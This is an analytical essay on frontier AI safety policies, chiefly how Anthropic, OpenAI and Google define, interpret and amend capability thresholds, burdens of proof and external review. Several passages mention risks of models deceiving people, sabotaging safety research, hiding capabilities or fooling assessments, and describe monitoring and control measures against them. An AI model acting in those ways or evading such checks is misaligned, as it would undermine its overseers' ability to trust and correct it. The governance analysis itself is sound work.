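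Computing power is much easier to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But nobody can tell from that figure whether a model understands virology, so Anthropic has used computing power mainly to decide when to test. It adjusts the amount for better training methods and calls the result effective compute. A fourfold increase in effective compute is the improvement Anthropic would have got from four times the computing power with its old methods. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would fully assess a model if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully assessed, or if there had been six months of improvements in how to get results out of a model.

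### The margin before the danger

A model can become dangerous between tests, so a careful drafter sets the condition to trigger somewhat early. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the warning threshold at 100. A model tested at 99 units doesn't reach it, so the company continues training until the next test, after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. That test triggers the warning and the company pauses, with the model still below the danger level by a factor of about 1.5. If the company had tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would have come at 792 units, when the model was already past the danger level.

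The remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover everything else that might go wrong, such as a test that missed part of the model's ability. If someone had found a way of using the model that was worth a doubling of effective compute, that gain alone would have exceeded the margin.

Anthropic also couldn't show that its tests gave warning at the right point. It had set the pass mark for its autonomy tasks at half to create the buffer, but that doesn't show how much further a model at the pass mark would have to improve to become dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It removed the figure from the policy, and from then on had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold and forecast informally how much the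 model might improve before the next round of tests.

Anthropic had good reason to drop the sixfold figure, which was more precise than the science behind it. But the company now decides case by case how much margin is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. Informal forecasts are least likely to help when that happens.

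### The burden of proof

The wording of a clause can determine whether safeguards are required, even when the model, the tests and the threshold are the same. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. That isn't a finding that the model has crossed, so a clause that requires safeguards only when the developer makes such a finding doesn't take effect. A clause that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out a crossing does take effect, because a 30 per cent chance is far too high to rule one out.

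Real policies rarely attach numbers to these phrases. In this illustration, a finding means a probability above 50 per cent, and "ruled out" means a probability below 5 per cent.

| Chance that the model has crossed | Clause that needs a finding | Clause that applies unless crossing is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 30% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 70% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

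The right burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. If *p* is the chance of danger, *h* the harm prevented and *c* the burden of the safeguards, as before, then safeguards are worth having when *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. Waiting until *p* reaches 50 per cent makes sense only if the harm is no more than twice the burden of the safeguards. If the harm is fifty times that burden, the developer should act at 2 per cent. For catastrophic risks this favours a clause that applies unless the developer can rule out the danger. The case for such a clause is weaker if it would halt all of a company's training, because *c* is then much larger.

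The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to test well. If a clause applies only when the developer finds a danger, a developer with weak tests finds nothing and doesn't have to act. A clause that applies in cases of doubt gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones can't remove the doubt. The developer could still declare too easily that it had ruled the danger out. As models improve, such a clause will also apply to more harmless ones. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed an earlier version of its threshold for automated AI research.

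Anthropic has written some conditions that require evidence of danger and others that require evidence of safety. Its statement for the 2023 British summit, *UK AI Safety Summit*, described safeguards that apply if a system "exhibits certain dangerous capabilities", which seems to require a finding that those capabilities exist. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was clearer and stricter, committing Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Version 3 also puts the burden on developers, by recommending that they argue for the safety of their models. But Anthropic's own promises to delay now take effect only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it has no duty to delay if that evidence is unclear.

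### Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was a model's ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons, and Anthropic was mainly worried about biological ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, the control group scored 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53, below the limit of 2.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that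 Anthropic released at the same time, raised them by a factor of 1.70.

Opus 4 was therefore below the limit, and this result alone would not have triggered a clause that required a finding. But the groups were small and the margins of error wide. With both scores at the ends of their ranges, the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial could hardly rule out a factor above 2.8. The commentary *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that the measure also has a ceiling. If the control group scores 25 per cent, a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125 per cent.

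The other evidence was mixed. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. But The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that both new models made critical errors that would have kept many people from succeeding in practice. On some automated biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released three months earlier.

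Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the decision, says that Anthropic was still studying whether the model needed the new safeguards and might remove them if it didn't. Anthropic had determined only that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4, and that Sonnet 4 was not close to needing ASL-3. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg ask how Anthropic reached its conclusion and what such evaluations can show about amateurs building bioweapons. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could act without answering the harder of these questions, because it needed to know only that its tests had not ruled out the danger.

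In Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic had also decided earlier, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them, and to start learning from their use.

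Version 2.2 required the safeguards once Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presented the step as caution that the policy allowed, and the company had made the decision in advance. It is therefore hard to say how far the clause compelled Anthropic to act. The threshold probably had its main effect earlier, by giving Anthropic a reason to build the safeguards at all.

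The safeguards were also fairly easy to switch on by then. Anthropic ran separate AI models that checked what users asked and what Opus 4 answered, at first only for biological weapons, and expected them to add a moderate amount to its computing costs. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. In the terms used above, *c* was low, and Anthropic kept the gain from continuing because it then released the model. The case is good evidence that a company will apply safeguards it has already built when its tests leave it in doubt, but much weaker evidence about whether it would halt because of the same doubt.

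### How much risk is acceptable

In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no figure for what it would accept. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, had criticised this kind of gap in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that in established risk management, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate, then works out what safeguards it needs. The RSP instead started from models' abilities, so readers could see which safeguards each ability would require but could not tell whether those safeguards were enough.

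To set the limit of 2.8 in the Opus 4 trial, for example, somebody had to judge that a smaller improvement in amateurs' plans would be tolerable. An outsider can't tell from the number alone what chance of a catastrophe that person accepted.

Campos returned to the question two years later in a paper with Stelling and colleagues that graded the policies of twelve companies. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its tolerance for risk, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. They argue that a company that sets no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that choice. A stated tolerance would also show outsiders when the company relaxed its standards. The researchers want each company to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection,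 and to show by modelling that the protection keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The usual reply is that nobody can yet calculate these risks. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, partly because they have long records of how pumps and valves fail. There is no such record of people using AI to make biological weapons. In the first RSP, Anthropic wrote that people disagreed fundamentally about how large its current risk was and even about "what increase in risk is meaningful". If a company set its limit at a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe, competent experts might give estimates for the same model that ran from 0.0001 to 1 per cent. The company could then find an expert to support almost any decision, and the numerical limit would make that decision look more scientific than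 it was.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies state how much risk they will accept and use that level to help set their capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A stated tolerance can be useful even when nobody can measure precisely whether a company is within it. A company that raised the chance of harm it accepts from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, for example, would have to do so publicly. It would still need a rough model of how a capability leads to harm, and critics could dispute that model too.

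Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The greater the benefits it expects from a model, the more risk it can accept. The policy sets no maximum level of risk, although Anthropic says that the Risk Reports it introduced with version 3 "quantify risk".

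## Who decides whether a condition has been met

Under nearly every conditional safety policy, the developer itself decides whether a condition has been met, even when that decision could oblige it to spend heavily or stop work. Anthropic's own staff, for example, decided that Claude Opus 4 should have stronger safeguards, though that decision placed little burden on the company.

Even an honest company may lean towards the answer that suits it. As before, safeguards are worth having when the chance of danger, *p*, is greater than *c*/*h*, the burden of the safeguards divided by the harm they prevent. The developer bears most of the burden, but most victims of a catastrophe would be other people. If the developer bears only a share *s* of the harm, its own interests favour safeguards only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*sh*). Suppose the harm is fifty times the burden and the developer bears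 a tenth of it. Society would want the safeguards if the chance of danger were above 2 per cent, but the developer would want them only if it were above 20 per cent. The company can drift towards the higher figure without anyone lying, if its staff demand a little more evidence for bad news than for good.

### Satisfaction clauses

A version of this problem arises in contract law with satisfaction clauses, which make a party's duty depend on whether that party is satisfied with something. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer called Mattei agreed to buy land beside the site of a shopping centre he was planning, but only if an agent obtained leases for the centre that satisfied him. The seller, Hopper, backed out and argued that Mattei had never promised anything, since he could always say he was dissatisfied. The Supreme Court of California held that the contract bound them both,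 because Mattei had to judge the leases in good faith and buy the land if he honestly found them satisfactory.

The court described two standards. If a clause concerns commercial value or whether a machine works, a judge asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or personal judgement, the judge asks only whether the party is honestly dissatisfied. The court applied the honesty standard to Mattei's leases because judging whether a lease is good involves so many considerations.

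The two standards, reasonableness and honesty, are useful for judging a developer's rulings, even though a safety policy isn't a sale of land. Whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws is rather like whether a furnace heats a house, because qualified people can check. A developer that denied its model could do this, against the evidence, would be acting unreasonably even if it was sincere. Whether a model's benefits justify its risks is more like the question about the leases, and outsiders can ask for little more than honesty.

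Mattei also had less reason to abuse his discretion than a developer does, because he lost land that he wanted if he rejected good leases. A developer that rejects good evidence of danger keeps its model and avoids the cost of the safeguards.

Hopper could also take Mattei to court, where a judge could examine his letters, question him under oath and rule against him. Nobody has all these powers over a developer's reading of its own policy. A company's board can overrule its managers, but relies on them for most of its information. An outside reviewer may investigate and publish an opinion but can't overrule anyone. Staff are often the best informed, but they also risk the most by objecting. The state can intervene where a law such as California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

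### The deciders inside the companies

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the RSO is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. McCandlish proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations, powers that a legal system would normally divide. This makes it clear who is responsible for the policy, but the person who would have to correct a mistaken interpretation is often the person who made it.

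The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. They must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an external review, and Anthropic needs the trust's consent to the choice of reviewer. The board also gets a quarterly summary of suspected breaches that employees have reported. If an employee's report concerns the RSO, at least one board member must be able to receive it. Employees can also ask informally whether something would violate the policy, which may be easier than accusing a colleague.

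Anthropic has admitted how much these decisions depend on judgement. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but wrote on its policy page that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all its models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. It could therefore do much of what crossing the threshold would have required without settling whether the model had crossed it.

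At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council approve the company's response when a model approaches a Critical Capability Level. These arrangements can stop a product team from approving its own model, but the decision stays within the company.

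### Reviewers from outside

Anthropic has set fairly strict rules for external review. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with Anthropic's staff. Reviewers receive nearly the whole Risk Report, and Anthropic asks them to say publicly within 30 days whether they disagree with the report's main claims and whether its public redactions are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise criticise the company freely.

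METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first two Risk Reports. In its review of the first, METR (2026) examined the argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's use of a staff survey, because earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. It wrote this second version to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to its report. So a reviewer with no power to overrule Anthropic could still get it to reconsider its argument.

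For the second report, METR had much more access. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

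McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since a faster race is one of the dangers the policy is about, but it would apply to almost any good evidence about this threshold. Readers therefore have to trust METR rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not sell models.

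The delay in outside review is harder to fix. On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. By then, judging by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. This is one argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access like that of its employees. They might notice that a model is nearing a threshold before the company deploys it. McCandlish said METR's work was separate from Anthropic's promise to admit such evaluators, but was a good illustration of why they would help. Unless the company agrees to accept an embedded evaluator's ruling, though, its executives still decide whether a condition has been met.

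### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best test so far of how a company decides whether its own conditions have been met. The worry behind the threshold is that AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems, which would then accelerate development further, so that all the other dangerous abilities arrived faster than anyone could prepare for them.

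A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met without such a model if progress accelerates dramatically. Version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, defined this as Anthropic observing or expecting AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automation accounted for much of the doubling, so that the trend "could lead to" still greater acceleration.

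Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean two years' progress in one. If computing power and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. A company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall far short of this, because the researchers might have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, made the acceleration test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it could.

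Suppose Anthropic's fastest progress before AI helped was 10 points a year on some index of capability. Growth in computing power then slows, so the company would now manage only 7 points a year without AI, but with AI it manages 15. This would count as a doubling under version 3.1, which compares the 15 with the 7 expected without AI, but not under version 3.4, which compares it with the earlier peak of 10.

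Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that AI might merely be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The distinction is sensible, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose changes to the policy, also decide whether the threshold has been met. This change took effect a week before the date on which the August report assessed Anthropic's models.

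### The August report

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

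METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to show acceleration early, implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

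The text of version 3.4 supports Anthropic's decision not to declare a crossing in August. The threshold is met if Anthropic "determine[s]" that progress has doubled, and a company whose best estimate is slightly below 2 can honestly decline to make that determination. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to rule a crossing out, so the same evidence would probably have led to the opposite result. Anthropic's change to the burden of proof in February allowed for cases like this.

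The way Anthropic reported its decision is harder to defend under the policy's text, which says the company intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". The public could not tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. A judge looking for bad faith under a satisfaction clause would be interested in this sort of gap between what a party wrote privately and what it told the other side. The gap doesn't prove bad faith, since the public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but nobody outside the company would have known about it without METR's review.

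### Had progress doubled by October?

METR's wider assessment covered newer models. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that people can specify and grade clearly. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so an analyst could reasonably have put the figure above or below 2.

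Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating on average in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the result.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives her own reading of the public assessment. She did not work on the project or see the redacted material. She argues that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was plausibly the reason.

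Her reading is reasonable, but it is less certain because the policy requires progress to have doubled compared with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, as well as compared with the past. METR put AI's share of the increase at roughly 80 per cent, which it described as a subjective estimate. If the earlier rate of progress was 1 and the present rate is 2, that share implies a rate of 1.2 without AI. The present rate is only about 1.67 times that, so the second requirement is not met. If progress had instead tripled, the rate without AI would be 1.4, and the present rate of 3 would meet both requirements. The ratio would also be higher if AI was already helping much before October 2025, because the true rate without it would then be lower.

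The text supports Anthropic's claim that the question was open, but it doesn't support treating the threshold as comfortably far away. The policy has no rule for a central estimate of about 2 with wide margins on both sides. The drafters could have given METR something to check by saying, for example, that the threshold is met when the chance of a doubling exceeds 20 per cent. Without such a rule, the RSO and the chief executive have to decide how sure they need to be that the threshold has been met.

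### The determination of 10 November

The ruling appeared in an unusual place, the prospectus Anthropic had filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A prospectus describes a company's business and risks to investors, and the company can face liability for misleading them. Zinner compared three versions.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
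| 2 November 2026 | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the ruling on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed an earlier sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

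Zinner points out that these statements are consistent, since the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy also allows a ruling of this kind, because Anthropic can meet the acceleration test by "expecting" a doubling as well as by observing one. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built its existing models, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late.

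But nearly everyone at Anthropic presumably expected AI to double the pace of research eventually, so on the loosest reading of "expect" the company had met the threshold long before November. A stricter reading requires it to expect the doubling soon and with some confidence, but the policy doesn't say how soon or how confidently. The text therefore supports the November ruling, but it might equally have supported one in August.

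An outsider would also struggle to check the grounds for it. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models. In the prospectus, Anthropic doesn't name the future models it means or say how much acceleration it expects from them. It is also unclear what changed between 2 and 10 November. METR published its two documents on 5 November, but Anthropic had seen them beforehand to redact them, and had already warned investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would report within weeks on its status under the policy.

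### What the policy requires after the crossing

Anthropic does not have to stop when a threshold is crossed. For this threshold, it plans to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers, and to keep logs of all critical development work. It will use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will also assess its models' behaviour systematically and test its assessment methods against deliberate attempts to fool them. Some of this was under way before the ruling. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and in October it had met its goal for finding holes in its weapons filters.

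The recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even the most powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights, and that its own chief executive couldn't cause one by getting round its controls. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these standards unilaterally, but it must say in its Risk Reports whether it believes it is meeting them.

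The November ruling also exposed a gap in the drafting. Several duties depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. But the acceleration test concerns the company's rate of progress, and Anthropic has said that its newest released model does not meet the threshold. It could therefore argue that it has crossed the threshold but has no highly capable model, so heavy redactions in a Risk Report don't yet require it to obtain an external review.

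Anthropic would have a weak case for avoiding external review altogether. Its plan for this threshold includes publishing Risk Reports "subject to external review" and doesn't make that review depend on a particular model or on redactions, so the better reading is that its next Risk Report needs an outside reviewer. Under Anthropic's timetable of three to six months, that report was due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. The duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so a ruling based on future models makes that duty harder to dismiss. The RSO is responsible for interpreting all these phrases.

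### GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic's difficulty was mostly in establishing the facts, while the dispute over OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was about what the policy meant. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. OpenAI did so as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by going ahead without the safeguards required for High cyber capability, which are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had also violated SB 53 by omitting them.

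OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human help. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous. Its tests of related skills had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

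The text supports the Midas Project's reading. The clause has a single condition, High cyber capability, and OpenAI had decided to treat the model as meeting it. OpenAI's reading adds a second condition that would excuse the company from the duty. OpenAI alone drafted the clause, and in contract law courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clear.

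OpenAI's reading has some basis in the clause's purpose. A model that quickly loses track of what it is doing is unlikely to carry out elaborate sabotage, so elaborate protection against it might be unnecessary. This would have been a good reason to amend the clause before the release. OpenAI could also have claimed to have met the duty by arguing that weak autonomy was itself enough protection, but it would then have had to show that its evidence about autonomy was reliable enough. Instead, it argued that the duty never arose, and so avoided having to meet the framework's standard for safeguards.

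When OpenAI was unsure how to rate the model's cyber capability, it chose the higher rating, but it then resolved the doubt about what that rating required in its own favour. A developer that does this can undo much of the value of a cautious threshold. Because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on both the capability and the safeguards, nobody independent of the company had to agree with either judgement before the release.

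### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute was over whether an "experimental" release required a published safety report. On 25 March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public under that label without publishing one, and within days people could use the model for free. Google said that it had tested the model for safety, that an experimental release was a way to gather feedback, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks after the launch and fuller results later in April, before making the model generally available in June.

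In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. The campaign group PauseAI, which organised the letter, wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

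Google's promises differ on whether an experimental release counts. The version of the Frontier Safety Framework then in force said that if a model had reached a Critical Capability Level, a corporate body had to approve its safety case before "general availability". This wording supports Google, since the company had not yet declared the model generally available. It also leaves a large loophole, because Google decides when to call a model generally available and can give it to millions of people before then.

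In July 2023, however, Google had joined other companies in promising the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. A model that any member of the public can open and use has been publicly released in the ordinary sense, whatever its maker calls it, so the critics' reading of this promise is the better one. In Seoul, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but they set no deadline for publishing the results. The parliamentarians therefore had a strong case for calling the release a deployment, but a weaker one for claiming that a late report was itself a breach of what Google had promised in Seoul.

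When Google published the missing report, it disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, although it judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level itself. The public had been using the model for about a month before Google released the evidence for that judgement.

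## Changing the policy after it is published

A developer that finds a condition inconvenient can change the wording instead of arguing about what it means. How much this weakens a policy depends on who can make the change, how quickly they can make it, and what the developer knows about its own models at the time.

### Who may amend, and how quickly

Since announcing its first policy in 2023, Anthropic has required its board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object to a change but can't block it. It has more power over the choice of external reviewers, which requires its consent.

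Under version 3.0, Anthropic doesn't have to give advance notice of a change or reasons for it, although it has usually given reasons. The amendment rule also leaves open whether a change can apply to a model already in training. Suppose Anthropic starts training a model in March, when the policy requires very strong security at some threshold, and early tests in May suggest that the model will reach that threshold. The board could approve a weaker requirement in June, publish it the same day and judge the finished model by it. The employer in the Halliburton case could not have done the equivalent, because its amendments did not apply to disputes it already knew about.

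### For and against easy amendment

The argument for making these policies easy to amend is that companies wrote their first conditions for systems nobody had built. In its first RSP, Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define its tests for the fourth safety level before training any model that needed the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because it had concluded that dangerous abilities don't group naturally into levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

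A bad rule can also make people less safe by taking up staff time that could have gone to something better. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, says the security standard in the old policy led the company to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He is not sure this was the best use of effort.

Early ignorance is a reason to replace a rule that has turned out badly, but not to let the company that gains from the change decide alone, or to apply the change at once. A company that wrote its conditions in ignorance should also find that some were too lax, as Anthropic did when it added a threshold for automated research in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025.

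The argument against easy amendment is that a condition doesn't constrain a company that can change it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The company will keep the conditions that are easy to meet and rewrite the difficult ones, so the policy will mostly require what the company would have done anyway.

Karnofsky replies that amendment is much harder than that. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. A company that can't amend a bad rule may also get around it in worse ways, such as reading it narrowly or running weak tests. These are good points, but a year of internal argument mainly constrains a company that is surprised by a threshold, and does little to constrain one that sees an expensive requirement coming two years ahead.

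An amendment is most suspect when the company already knows which of its models will benefit. If the company changes a rule long before any model is near the threshold, it has less reason to favour itself, and critics have time to object.

### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the RSP with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
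|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm | No general commitment to pause; promises to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | A fourth safety level, with details to follow | Recommendations to the whole industry, plus more modest company plans |
| Theft of model weights by states | Protection required at the highest research threshold and expected at the higher weapons threshold | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises research on stronger security |
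| Automated research | Two thresholds, the lower being a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| Other risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems |
| Existing third-level safeguards | In force | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
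| Published plans | Non-binding descriptions of some future safeguards | Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals |
| Published assessments | Key materials on tests and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| External review | Input from outside experts | Public review of a Risk Report that is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model |

Anthropic also kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for reporting breaches and the yearly outside check on procedure.

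The Risk Reports added new disclosure duties. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic thinks the danger from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must explain that reasoning and say what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It must also report any important departure from the safeguards it described last time. Karnofsky had seen this sort of duty work on a small scale. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in May 2025, colleagues discussing whether to weaken a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

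The new requirement for external review did not apply to any model Anthropic had at the time. The company therefore replaced a promise about its future models with some disclosure that began at once and a duty of review that might not apply for years. But less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research.

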